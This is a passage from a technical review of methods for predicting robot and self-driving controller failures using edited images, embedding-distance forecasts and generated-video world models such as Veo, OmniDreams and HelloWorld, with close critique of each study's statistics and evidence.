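3. Measure how far this embedding is from the nearest embeddings of training images.
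4. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Predict that the success rate equals one minus the flagged share.

The distance between two embeddings a and b depends on the angle between them:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Two embeddings at right angles have a distance of 1. An image's anomaly score s is its average distance to the k nearest training embeddings, with k = 5 or 10 in the main experiments.

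To set the threshold τ, the tester computes the scores of n ordinary validation images, which the policy's training did not include. If R is the policy's ordinary success rate, then

τ = the ⌈(n + 1) · R⌉-th smallest validation score

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The forecast for a condition f is

R_f ≈ 1 − (edited images with s > τ) / (all edited images)

Suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary trials and there are 100 validation images. Then 101 × 0.65 = 65.65, so the threshold is the 66th smallest distance, and 34 validation images lie beyond it. If 90 of 100 edited images also lie beyond it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

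Because the embedding comes from the policy itself, the same edited images can lead to different forecasts for different policies. If a policy has learned to ignore the tabletop's colour, a blue tabletop will hardly change the embedding, and RoboART will predict little harm. The autoencoder that Baresi and colleagues used to measure unfamiliarity couldn't account for such differences between controllers, since it was separate from them.

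The threshold rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms. Here it ensures that a new ordinary image has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, provided it comes from the same source as the validation images. The share of flagged images then roughly matches the failure rate under ordinary conditions, but the flagged images need not come from the episodes that fail. A detector that flagged 35% of images at random would also "predict" 65% success, but it would match the actual outcome in only about 55% of episodes (0.65² + 0.35²). Only trials under changed conditions can show whether the distances help predict failures.

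### Twelve conditions on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials in which a Kuka arm had to grasp a chosen object. The training data consisted of over 3,000 automatically collected demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink mat on the table. The twelve test conditions were red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table backgrounds; a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop and a candle; a person close to the table; and a different table height.

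Both policies use diffusion to generate motions instead of images. The "diffusion policy" generates the arm's joint movements directly. The "hybrid policy" can also choose a single point for the arm to reach, and a conventional motion planner then computes the path. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials. RoboART made its forecasts from 100 edited images per condition, and the team compared those forecasts with the results of at least 20 real trials for each policy and condition. They also ran the distance detector on real photographs from the start of those trials.

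| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in success rate, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error in success rate, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With twelve conditions, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of about two places in the ranking. Because there are so few conditions, the approximate 95% intervals are wide, from 0.4 to 0.95 for the hybrid policy and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the diffusion policy. The conditions also come in families, and much of the ranking consists of ordering the distractors, the colours and the table height correctly.

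Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, even though the training demonstrations included many object positions. A person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the change in table height would be more disruptive.

However, the edit for table height only approximated a higher table. The team used the image editor to change the colour of the mat, then zoomed in on the table. Zooming makes objects look closer to the overhead camera, as a higher table would, but the new colour could make an image unfamiliar by itself. If the mat in the real trials was still pink, RoboART's forecast may have been right partly because of an irrelevant colour change. Forecasts from the zoom alone and the colour alone would show how much each contributed.

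### How much of the error is noise

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or about 0.11, and the 95% interval extends about 0.21 either way. The 100 edited images add a smaller sampling error. With both errors, even a perfect method would appear to be off by about 0.06 to 0.10 on average, depending on the true success rate.

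The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could show. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of up to 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is reasonable for a single condition, but noise alone is very unlikely to produce an average error of 0.19 over twelve conditions.

Some of the diffusion policy's error could come from its ordinary success rate, which sets the threshold for every condition. That rate was measured in only 30 trials, so its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 82%. In the example with 100 validation images, a rate of 80% would put the threshold at the 81st smallest distance instead of the 66th and raise all the forecasts.

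The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the detector's settings. With other values of k and other numbers of training images, the hybrid policy's correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 and its average error from 0.10 to 0.23. The diffusion policy's correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. The main results use settings near the favourable end of these ranges. If the team chose those settings after comparing forecasts with the hardware results, someone testing a new robot should expect somewhat worse accuracy, because they would have no hardware results to tune on.

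### Unfamiliar images and actual failures

The real photographs test RoboART's premise more strictly, because they came from the same trials that measured success. If the policy failed in exactly the trials with unfamiliar starting images, the forecasts would match the measured rates exactly, even with few trials. They were off by 0.20 and 0.21 on average, but the correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 show that unfamiliarity is still useful for ranking conditions.

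For the hybrid policy, edited images gave better forecasts than real ones, which is odd if an edit only approximates a photograph. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had about 20 real images per condition and 100 edited ones, so the difference in sample size may explain the result. Two errors may also partly cancel. If the detector flags too many images, an edit that looks milder than the real condition will bring the forecast closer to the truth.

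The diffusion policy provides some evidence for this explanation. With the usual threshold, the detector flagged most of the real images from the changed conditions. The team considered this too strict and recalculated the threshold as if the ordinary success rate were 80%. They describe no such adjustment for the edited images, although the number of reference images also differed. The adjustment also means that the error of 0.21 doesn't come from a blind forecast, because a tester without hardware results couldn't have known whether the detector was too strict or the policy was about to fail.

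Other experiments show that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports success rates on three simulated tasks of 89%, 60% and 40% in familiar scenes, and 57%, 36% and 29% in unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar scenes were harder in every task, which supports using distance to rank conditions. But a detector that recognised every unfamiliar scene and predicted failure there, and success everywhere else, would have been right about only 55 to 63% of the episodes. RoboART adjusts its threshold to the policy's success rate, so it wouldn't make exactly these mistakes, but it can't distinguish unfamiliar scenes where the policy succeeds from those where it fails.

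Policies also fail on familiar images. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) notes that a policy that samples motions from a learned distribution can draw a bad one. The paper's failure detector can therefore use the planned actions as well as the images, and it keeps checking while the robot works.

Testers also cannot assume that the conditions that most affect one robot will most affect another. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), new backgrounds and textures cut one diffusion policy's success from 11 out of 20 trials to zero, but a policy of the same type with different training data succeeded in 17 out of 20 under those conditions. The background only moderately affected Majumdar and colleagues' hybrid policy. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found the policy in its trials least sensitive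 to table height and most sensitive to object position. The sizes of the changes differed between these studies, but the results still favour testing each policy individually.

### Collecting data where the forecast is worst

Majumdar and colleagues used the forecasts to choose new training data for the hybrid policy. They recorded about 100 demonstrations, roughly an hour's worth, in each of the three conditions where the policy was forecast to do worst: blue lighting, a different table height and a blue background. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often as before in these conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under the other lighting and background colours, for which the team had collected no new data.

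These ratios look large partly because the starting rates were low. The experiment also had no comparison policy trained on the same amount of new data from other conditions, such as scenes with a candle or a laptop, so it shows that the additional data helped, but not how much using the forecasts to choose that data contributed.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, compared ways of choosing which data to collect. They object that red teaming estimates how a policy performs now without modelling how it will improve. Their method trains several policies with different amounts of data for each condition and fits the curve 1 − a · n^b to their success rates, where n is the number of demonstrations and b is negative. It then collects data where the curve predicts the largest gain. On five simulated tasks with 100 new demonstrations,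 the average success rate was 66.9% with this method, 58.5% when all the new data went to the condition with the lowest success, and 55.4% when the data was divided equally.

Targeting the weakest condition was therefore slightly better than an equal split on average, but worse on some tasks. If a policy does badly in a condition because the task is hard there, 100 more demonstrations may not help much. Zha and colleagues also built curves from embedding similarity, a measure like RoboART's, and report that these curves guided data collection almost as well as those built from success rates. Such distances may therefore be good enough for choosing data even when they estimate the success rate poorly.

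### What a starting image leaves out

The edit-to-real gap is Majumdar and colleagues' term for the difference between an edited image and what a camera would record. To simulate coloured lighting, they use an instruction to add an intense tint to the bottom half of the overhead camera's image. This leaves the shadows unchanged, so the forecast could be too optimistic for a policy that uses shadows to locate objects. The mismatch between the overhead and wrist images could instead make the forecast too pessimistic. No real scene could produce that pair, so their combined embedding may be unfamiliar even though the policy would cope with a real trash can.

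RoboART edits only the first image of an episode, before the arm has moved. The policy then receives new images about once a second, for up to 30 rounds. A person who looks harmless at the start may later reach across the table. Even if the scene stays still, a small error in the first motion puts the gripper in a position that the training data may not include, and the next image will be less familiar than the first. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in each episode, which would cover more of these situations. But those images would still come from ordinary runs, so they wouldn't show where the arm would go under the new condition.

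Some changes don't appear in the image. A full can and an empty can of the same brand look alike, so RoboART makes the same forecast for both, although the full one is more likely to slip from the gripper. Majumdar and colleagues recommend physics simulation for such changes.

### Running the policy in generated video

A video generator can simulate the whole episode if it predicts the next camera frames from past frames and the controller's actions. Such a generator is called a world model. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early version of this approach preserved the ranking of policies. It reproduced the arm's movements well but had trouble reproducing how objects respond to contact.

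The Gemini Robotics Team (2025) applied the approach to changed conditions in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team started with an edited overhead image, as RoboART does. A version of the video generator Veo 2 then produced matching images for the robot's three other cameras, which made the views less likely to contradict one another. The policy chose its movements from these images, Veo generated the next frames, and the cycle continued for eight seconds. People watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

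The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real cloths, soft toys and household objects. For their strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that added toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. If the correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each type of change (background, small toys, large toys and target object), chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 14% of the time.

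The team also reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. For each condition, they find the others that Veo ranked on the wrong side of it and record the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these differences. With four conditions, one swapped pair whose real success rates differed by 12 points would produce 0.06, so Veo misordered only conditions of similar difficulty.

The success rates predicted with Veo were consistently lower than the real ones. Veo sometimes makes mistakes during contact, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. A tester who relies on the unadjusted predictions could reject a policy that would work well enough.

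Unlike an embedding distance, a video can show how a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana instead. In one simulated safety test, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced these unsafe behaviours on the real robot with props. They give only examples and no overall rate, so it isn't clear how many of the hazards in the generated videos would be false alarms.

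### Agreement with hardware since Veo

Several papers from 2026 report simulators that agree more closely with real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) run policies inside world models, while *WorldComposer* (2026) uses generated 3D scenes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) generates video from a first image and a complete sequence of the policy's actions.

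| Source | What it compared with real results | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy under several types of change | 0.86 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies on a public leaderboard | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies in 90 matched sessions each | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies, three tasks, several levels of change | 0.91 |
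| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.885 (average over tasks) |

Only the Veo figure isolates the effect of different conditions on one policy. Most of the others measure whether a simulator distinguishes good policies from bad ones, which is easier if the policies differ widely. The result from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* is also less useful for forecasting than its correlation suggests, because the generator needs the policy's actions in advance, and a tester doesn't know what those would be in an untried condition.

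Predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far off. ProWorld's predictions follow the line y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y is the predicted one, both in percent. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore be predicted to succeed about 19% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would be predicted to succeed about 84% of the time. In *PrimeSim* (2026), which compared predictions with results from a conventional simulator instead of hardware, one world model had a correlation of 0.91, but its predictions for the three best policies were 12 to 18 points too low.

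The direction of the error also varies. Tasks were easier in the world models of *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) than in reality, although the study had only five real trials per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one way this can happen, as existing world models often showed a completed grasp when the gripper had missed. For someone looking for failures, this optimism is worse than Veo's pessimism because it hides them. Training on failed attempts helps. In ProWorld, it lowered the predicted success rate from 26% to 19% for a policy whose real rate was 10%.

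A simulator that works for one task may not work for another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The most accurate model depended on the task and on whether the models were compared on the type of failure or the stage at which it occurred. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that the agreement reported in published studies applies only to the policies and measures in each study, and doesn't show that single episodes can be predicted reliably.

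RoboART takes less computation because it needs no video, so a tester could use it to screen hundreds of conditions and simulate only a shortlist. RoboWorld's comparison of eight policies took about 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Testers should also run some real trials in conditions where neither RoboART nor the simulator predicts trouble, because otherwise they won't find the harmful conditions that both methods missed.

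## Generated video as the test environment

In Baresi and colleagues' driving tests, a simulator drew every frame and a generator repainted it. A driving world model, like the world models that simulate robot arms, generates frames without a simulator's drawing. It takes past camera frames, the controller's action, usually a layout of the road and its users, and a text prompt, and generates the next camera frames.

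In the notation of the closed loop, the simplest version is

I_{k+1} = W(I_1, ..., I_k, u_k, T)

where W is the world model and T the prompt. This loop has no state s. Nothing in it records where the car is, so someone has to judge from the pictures whether it has left its lane, as people did with Veo's videos of robot arms. Other systems keep the state outside the video model:

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k)

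I_{k+1} = W(I_1, ..., I_k, M(s_{k+1}), T)

M draws the layout from the camera's viewpoint in the new state. A conventional simulator still moves the car and detects collisions, while W supplies all the camera images.

GAIA-1, from 2023, is close to the first version. According to *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents a later driving world model, GAIA-1 predicts video piece by piece from text and vehicle actions. Its successor GAIA-2 added several cameras and control over other road users. DriveArena follows the second version. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a traffic manager that moves the vehicles and checks for collisions, a generator called WorldDreamer that produces the camera images, and a driving model that the tester can replace. NVIDIA's OmniDreams keeps this division and generates video in real time.

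### One cycle of OmniDreams

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model with two billion parameters. NVIDIA's researchers started from the company's general video generator, Cosmos, and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. OmniDreams works with AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, and with a driving model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. A drive starts from a single image per camera and then repeats this cycle:

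1. The driving model receives the latest frames and plans a trajectory.
2. AlpaSim commits the car to that trajectory for the next 8 or 16 frames and fixes the paths of the other road users for the same period.
3. A renderer draws the layout for each camera, with lane lines, crosswalks, poles and signs as lines and surfaces, and road users as shaded boxes.
4. OmniDreams generates the frames in two denoising steps, using the layout, the prompt and stored features of recent frames.
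5. AlpaSim hands each frame to the driving model at the moment when a camera would have recorded it.

The driving model's action reaches OmniDreams only through the layout. If the car steers left, the lane lines in the next layout shift to the right.

The prompt controls weather, lighting and time of day, while the layout fixes the geometry. To change the weather in a recorded scene, the tester also has to change the first image, because the model starts from it. A mistake in that image can persist through the drive, so the checks for single edited images are still useful. As with edited images, "heavy snow" in the prompt doesn't change the tyres' grip. Traffic lights also remain a problem, because signs and signals are grey in the paper's example layout, which fixes a light's position but apparently not whether it is red.

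The recordings used for training have 30 frames per second. The table shows how fast OmniDreams generates video on GB300 data-centre processors.

| Cameras | Processors | Time per batch | Frames per second, per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 118 ms for 8 frames | 68 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,289 ms for 16 frames | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 151 ms for 16 frames | 105 |

Generating a 20-second drive with four cameras therefore takes about 48 seconds on one processor and 6 seconds on 16. Using one processor takes about half as much total processor time, so a tester with hundreds of scenes would do better to run 16 drives at once, one on each processor. Real-time speed is mainly useful when a person or physical hardware takes part in the test, since AlpaSim can otherwise stop its clock and wait.

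Batch length matters more for the driving. The car can't change its plan during a 16-frame batch, which lasts 533 milliseconds, so at 20 m/s it travels almost 11 metres between decisions. Alpamayo's usual test protocol has it replan ten times a second, so a collision in OmniDreams could result from the slower replanning rather than a weakness in the driving model. NVIDIA's researchers want to reduce the batch to a single frame.

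### When the model feeds on its own output

An ordinary video generator produces all the frames of a clip together, so its early frames can depend on later ones. In a closed loop this is impossible, because the later frames depend on actions that the driving model hasn't chosen yet. OmniDreams therefore generates video causally:

p(x_1, ..., x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · ... · p(x_n | x_1, ..., x_{n−1})

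Each x is a frame or a batch of frames. During training, a mask stops the network from using any frame later than the ones it is predicting.

Causally generated video can drift, meaning it gradually becomes less realistic. A model trained on recorded histories learns to continue recorded video, but during a test it has to continue its own output. If it slightly warps a lane line, the warped line becomes part of the history for the next batch, which may warp it further. DAVE-2 needed off-course views in its training data for a similar reason.

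The HelloWorld team gives its model comparable practice in two ways. In "context corruption", the training program damages the recorded history with errors the developers can anticipate, such as noise, poorer image quality and spatial distortions. In "Self-Rollout Alignment", the model generates its own history, which contains the errors it actually makes, and the training program scores how well it predicts the next batch from that history.

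There is some evidence that training a video model on its own output helps. HelloWorld's fast version learned in two stages, first from recorded histories and then from histories it generated itself. Over 100 frames, or about ten seconds, the camera's path was off by 2.9 metres after the first stage and 1.9 metres after the second. The second stage also used a different training objective, which may explain part of the improvement.

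Drift still grows with time. For single-camera video, *HelloWorld* reports a position error of 0.68 metres over 29 frames and 5.59 metres over 100 frames. If the two sets of clips were equally difficult, the error grew to about eight times its size in videos about three and a half times as long. NVIDIA's researchers instead measured drift in picture quality, using the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos. Lower scores mean closer matches. They first trained OmniDreams to imitate a slower "teacher" model, which generates all the frames of a clip together, and then continued with a second teacher that had learned from longer videos. The table compares the results after each stage.

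| Part of the drive | FVD, short-video teacher | FVD, long-video teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 s | 109 | 96 |
| 5–10 s | 183 | 151 |
| 10–15 s | 258 | 203 |
| 15–20 s | 409 | 268 |

The long-video teacher reduced the drift considerably, but the last five seconds still scored almost three times as high as the first five. A failure 18 seconds into a drive is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure after three seconds. If the recording covers that part of the road, the tester can start a new drive from a real image taken shortly before the failure and see whether it happens again.

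OmniDreams also keeps only about the last second of video (24 frames with one camera, 32 with four), plus the first image of the drive. A parked van hidden behind a truck for three seconds could reappear in another colour, because the layout contains only its box. A loose tyre that isn't in the layout might not reappear at all.

### Keeping the cameras consistent

With several cameras, OmniDreams generates each new frame using earlier frames from the same camera and the other cameras' frames from the same instant. For four cameras and eight time steps, this takes 4 × 8² + 8 × 4² = 384 comparisons between frames, whereas comparing every frame with every other would take 32 × 32 = 1,024.

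HelloWorld measures how geometrically consistent its camera views are with each other. When two calibrated cameras see the same point, its position in one image restricts it to a line in the other, and the error is the distance from that line. The error averaged 1.7 pixels for real video, 4.2 for HelloWorld's slow version, 3.5 for its fast version, and 6.5 for NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer 2.5. A point can lie on the correct line and still be at the wrong distance from the car, so this measure may miss errors that matter to a controller that estimates depth from two cameras.

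HelloWorld also generates LiDAR scans from its camera images. This would avoid the mismatch in Baresi and colleagues' CARLA test, where InterFuser received a clean scan during a dust storm. But if the generated images leave out a pedestrian, the scan will probably leave her out too, whereas a real LiDAR might detect someone the cameras missed.

### Four driving models in 501 scenes

NVIDIA's researchers tested whether OmniDreams gives the same results as NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes with Gaussian splatting. They ran four driving models through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each in both simulators. Three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and the fourth was a smaller model the team had built from OmniDreams. The models ranked in the same order in both simulators by total number of collisions and road departures. The OmniDreams-based model had the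 fewest, followed by Alpamayo with four, two and one cameras.

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time. However, three of the four were the same model with progressively fewer cameras, and most engineers would have guessed their order. The OmniDreams-based model might have had an advantage on images generated by OmniDreams, the model it was built on. Since it also came first in NuRec, this advantage can't fully explain its rank.

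The matching rankings are indirect evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, because they compare it with another simulator, NuRec. NVIDIA's researchers, who call the rankings "direct evidence", treat NuRec as a stand-in for reality because its images closely match the recording near the original route. They counted incidents only within four metres of that route. They also used only scenes that NuRec could reconstruct, so the weather was the same as in the recording. The rankings have therefore been shown to agree only under conditions where a tester could have used NuRec instead.

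OmniDreams is more useful away from the recorded route and in new conditions, but the evidence there is mostly about image quality. As the car moved further from its original path, NuRec's FVD rose sharply while OmniDreams' stayed much steadier. The paper illustrates changes of weather and time of day with example images. It also shows uncommon objects on the road, which required extra training. The researchers randomly removed the boxes of moving objects from the layout to teach the model to keep an object moving without a box. A tester could then paint an animal into the first image and watch how the driving model reacts. But an animal without a box is presumably missing from AlpaSim's state too, so the simulator wouldn't register a collision with it.

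### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and generates both camera and LiDAR data. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists the Waymo model's inputs as driving actions, scene layouts and text prompts. Waymo's engineers can use the model to alter the route, weather or time of day in a recorded drive. According to the news report *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model*, the company seems more interested in altering real videos than in inventing whole scenes. The model can also take an ordinary dashcam video and generate the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

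In one of Waymo's examples, its driving software evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation begins with a real event and then switches to generated camera and LiDAR data. Waymo says an efficient version of the model produces this data in real time. The example shows that the software can drive inside the generated scene, but a single success doesn't show how often it would fail. There is also no recording to compare the scene with after the switch.

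Other examples include an elephant and a tornado. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo as saying that Genie 3 has "strong world knowledge" from training on a large and diverse set of videos. Finding failures is only one use for such scenes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes them as a way to train the driving software on rare situations.

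The systems therefore offer very different kinds of evidence:

| System | Evidence about driving | Evidence about generated images |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | Incidents for four driving models in 501 recorded scenes | FVD, lane and vehicle detection, examples of new weather and objects |
| Waymo World Model | A simulated escape from a wrong-way vehicle | Examples of rare events |
| HelloWorld | Accuracy of prescribed camera paths | Picture quality, agreement between cameras, examples of new weather and accidents |

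Only the OmniDreams comparison counts failures, but it doesn't test conditions introduced by a prompt. The HelloWorld team writes that a validated closed loop also needs vehicle dynamics, reactive traffic, and measurements with a driving model in the loop.

### The dispute over learned physics

Baresi and colleagues kept a conventional simulator, arguing that learned ones lack the physics and the crash data to show failures correctly. The shortage of data is easy to confirm. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite the "curse of rarity", the scarcity of dangerous events in ordinary driving data. HelloWorld's developers began with 1.9 million 40-second clips, 83% of them tagged "straight road". Only about 0.5% of the short segments cut from their selected clips contained braking or acceleration of 3 m/s² or more. An emergency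 stop on a dry road can reach about 7 m/s², so training on such data gives a model few examples of hard braking and presumably even fewer of crashes.

One of HelloWorld's own demonstrations also supports the sceptics. The team gave the model a path across a road barrier into the oncoming lane, and the generated video followed it and kept the scene coherent. This shows good camera control, but a real car would have hit the barrier. If a controller steered into that barrier during a test, the video alone would show the car reaching the other side safely.

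The developers' first answer is to control the generator more tightly. In OmniDreams, AlpaSim calculates the car's motion and detects collisions, so the video model only has to draw the approach to a crash convincingly, not what happens to the car in it. This answers much of the objection about physics, except for anything AlpaSim doesn't represent, such as the animal without a box. The approach can also look unusual, for example when the side of another car fills the picture, and ordinary driving data contain few such views.

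A second answer is to use larger video collections. Videos from outside the driving industry include elephants, storms and accidents, which may be why Genie 3 can generate them. However, few of these videos record how the driver steered and braked, so a model could learn what a skid looks like without learning which action causes it. Waymo's examples are evidence that Genie 3 can generate rare events, but they can't show that it predicts the consequences of an action.

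Developers also increase the share of rare events in the training data or generate new ones. NVIDIA's researchers searched their recordings for rare weather, construction zones and complex interactions and gave those clips more weight. HelloWorld's developers removed common clips and kept all the rare ones, which made the rare clips' share 3.7 times as large. Both methods give unusual events more influence on training, but neither adds new ones. Generated accidents can add variety, but any physics in them has to come from the generator or the simulator that controls it.

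Recordings of real near-crashes could provide a more direct test. Researchers could keep them out of training, give the model the first second of each along with the driver's steering and braking, and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording.

### Admissibility checks for a world model

A tester normally assumes that the simulator is reliable and the controller might not be. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that a world model has to earn this trust first, because it's a learned system too. It learns

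p(o′ | o, a)

the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and action a. The training data contain only the actions that human drivers chose. If nobody in the data swerved on an empty road, the model has no examples of what the camera would see, and a faulty controller is exactly the kind that might swerve there.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. A world model must satisfy each level before it can claim the next.

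| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video is coherent and looks realistic |
| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Within stated conditions and a stated time limit, the responses match reality, and the system detects and refuses inputs outside those limits |
| L3 | The tester can tell failures of the simulator from failures of the controller |
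| L4 | Within the stated limits, results in the simulator predict results in the real world |

L0 and L1 don't support any conclusion about safety. To show that the two measure different things, the researchers tested two public world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 driving commands, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then estimated from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

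| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Correct manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Final position within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. A tester who chose by FVD would have picked the wrong model. Two models aren't enough to show how often this happens, and the researchers took Vista's videos from an earlier benchmark but generated Epona's themselves. The scoring network's errors, about 0.8 metres on real video, are too small to explain the difference.

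Even Epona failed to show the car making the commanded manoeuvre in almost half of its videos. If a controller brakes but the video shows the car driving on, a collision in that video is weak evidence about the controller.

Both models nevertheless pass L1, because they only have to do significantly better than chance. With eight possible manoeuvres, chance is 12.5%, and with 400 commands a model that obeyed about 16% of them would pass. The time limit is generous too. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 metres because it's half the width of a lane, but a car 1.8 metres wide touches the line after drifting 0.9 metres sideways. The measure also averages the error over the whole period, so if the error grows steadily, it ends at about twice the average. On the other hand, some of the error lies along the road and wouldn't take the car out of its lane.

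These times don't transfer directly to OmniDreams, where each batch receives a new layout drawn from the car's true position. This should stop position errors from accumulating in the same way, though the generated image can still differ from the layout. OmniDreams hasn't reached L4 either. The comparison with NuRec resembles the evidence required for L4, but that evidence must come from the real world. The levels below L4 also require stated limits and a way to refuse inputs outside them. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that general methods for L2 don't exist yet and that L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce.

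### WM-Cov and the decision to stop testing

A tester with a trustworthy world model would still have to decide how many drives are enough. Counting prompts doesn't settle this, because the generator may not produce what the prompt asked for, and counting crashes doesn't either, because some may be artefacts or repeats. WM-Cov, the method by Cui and colleagues, sorts possible drives into categories, or "bins", and keeps three sets of them: the bins the tester requested, the bins that actually occurred, and the bins with valid evidence. It then calculates

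C(requested → realised) = |realised ∩ requested| / |requested|

C(realised → valid) = |valid| / |realised|

C(valid) = |valid ∩ requested| / |requested|

where |...| is the number of bins in a set and ∩ means the bins that two sets share.

Suppose a tester requests four kinds of weather, each with three kinds of encounter, which makes 12 bins. The drives cover nine of these and three others that the tester did not request. After removing artefacts, the tester has valid evidence in eight bins, six of them requested. The three values are 9/12 = 75%, 8/12 = 67% and 6/12 = 50%. Every prompt produced a video, but half of the requested bins still have no valid evidence.

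WM-Cov requires a label for each drive before counting it as valid. A plausible collision, a plausible near miss and a safe drive all count as evidence, but a repeated failure counts only once towards the variety of failures. A drive doesn't count if the requested condition never appeared or if the simulator caused the event, for example when a car stops suddenly because the map has a gap in the road.

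Cui and colleagues tried the method on DriveArena with two driving models, UniAD and VAD, using six prompts and drives of 5 and 7.5 seconds. Of 360 requested drives, 304 were fully completed and 56 only partly. Most of the partly completed drives were long ones. UniAD completed 84 of 90 short drives and 58 of 90 long ones, while VAD completed all 90 short drives and 72 of 90 long ones. In one group of 15 long drives, UniAD produced no responses. Without that group, its completion rate for long drives was 77%, close to VAD's 80%, so it would be wrong to interpret the original gap as a difference in driving ability. The researchers didn't evaluate whether the fog or rain in the prompts appeared convincingly in the images.

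They also applied WM-Cov to 1,219 events from TeraSim and SUMO and labelled 690 of them (57%) as artefacts. These tools simulate traffic without generating video, so the 57% isn't an estimate for world models. When the researchers selected 100 events only to cover as many bins as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. WM-Cov's selection, which also rewards risk and realism and penalises artefacts and repetition, contained 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost the same coverage.

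That result looks better than it is, because the selection already used a score for artefact risk. It also depends mostly on the labels. In this set of events, a tester who counted only collisions may have avoided every artefact, since there were 230 collisions and 230 valid failures, and the number of hard-braking events (989) equals the number of near misses and artefacts combined. Generated video will probably be harder to sort. In a check of 141 events, the reviewers agreed completely about artefacts but chose the same exact label only 41% of the time, mainly because they disagreed about duplicates.

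WM-Cov recommends stopping when recent drives add little new coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and artefacts are under control. In one demonstration on a mixed set of events, selection stopped after 66 events, but the stopping rule didn't check the precision of the failure rate. A precise estimate can require many more drives. If a controller fails in 5% of drives, a tester needs about 290 randomly chosen drives for a 95% interval five percentage points wide. Drives selected for their risk can't supply this estimate because they are chosen to include more failures than a random sample would.

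New failures can also stop appearing because the generated videos vary too little. If the generator always draws rain as drizzle, a few drives will cover the "rain" bin and further drives will reveal nothing new, but the controller may still fail in a downpour. Separate bins for light and heavy rain would expose this gap, provided the tester checks what the images show instead of relying on the prompt.

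## From a failure on generated images to a claim about the real world

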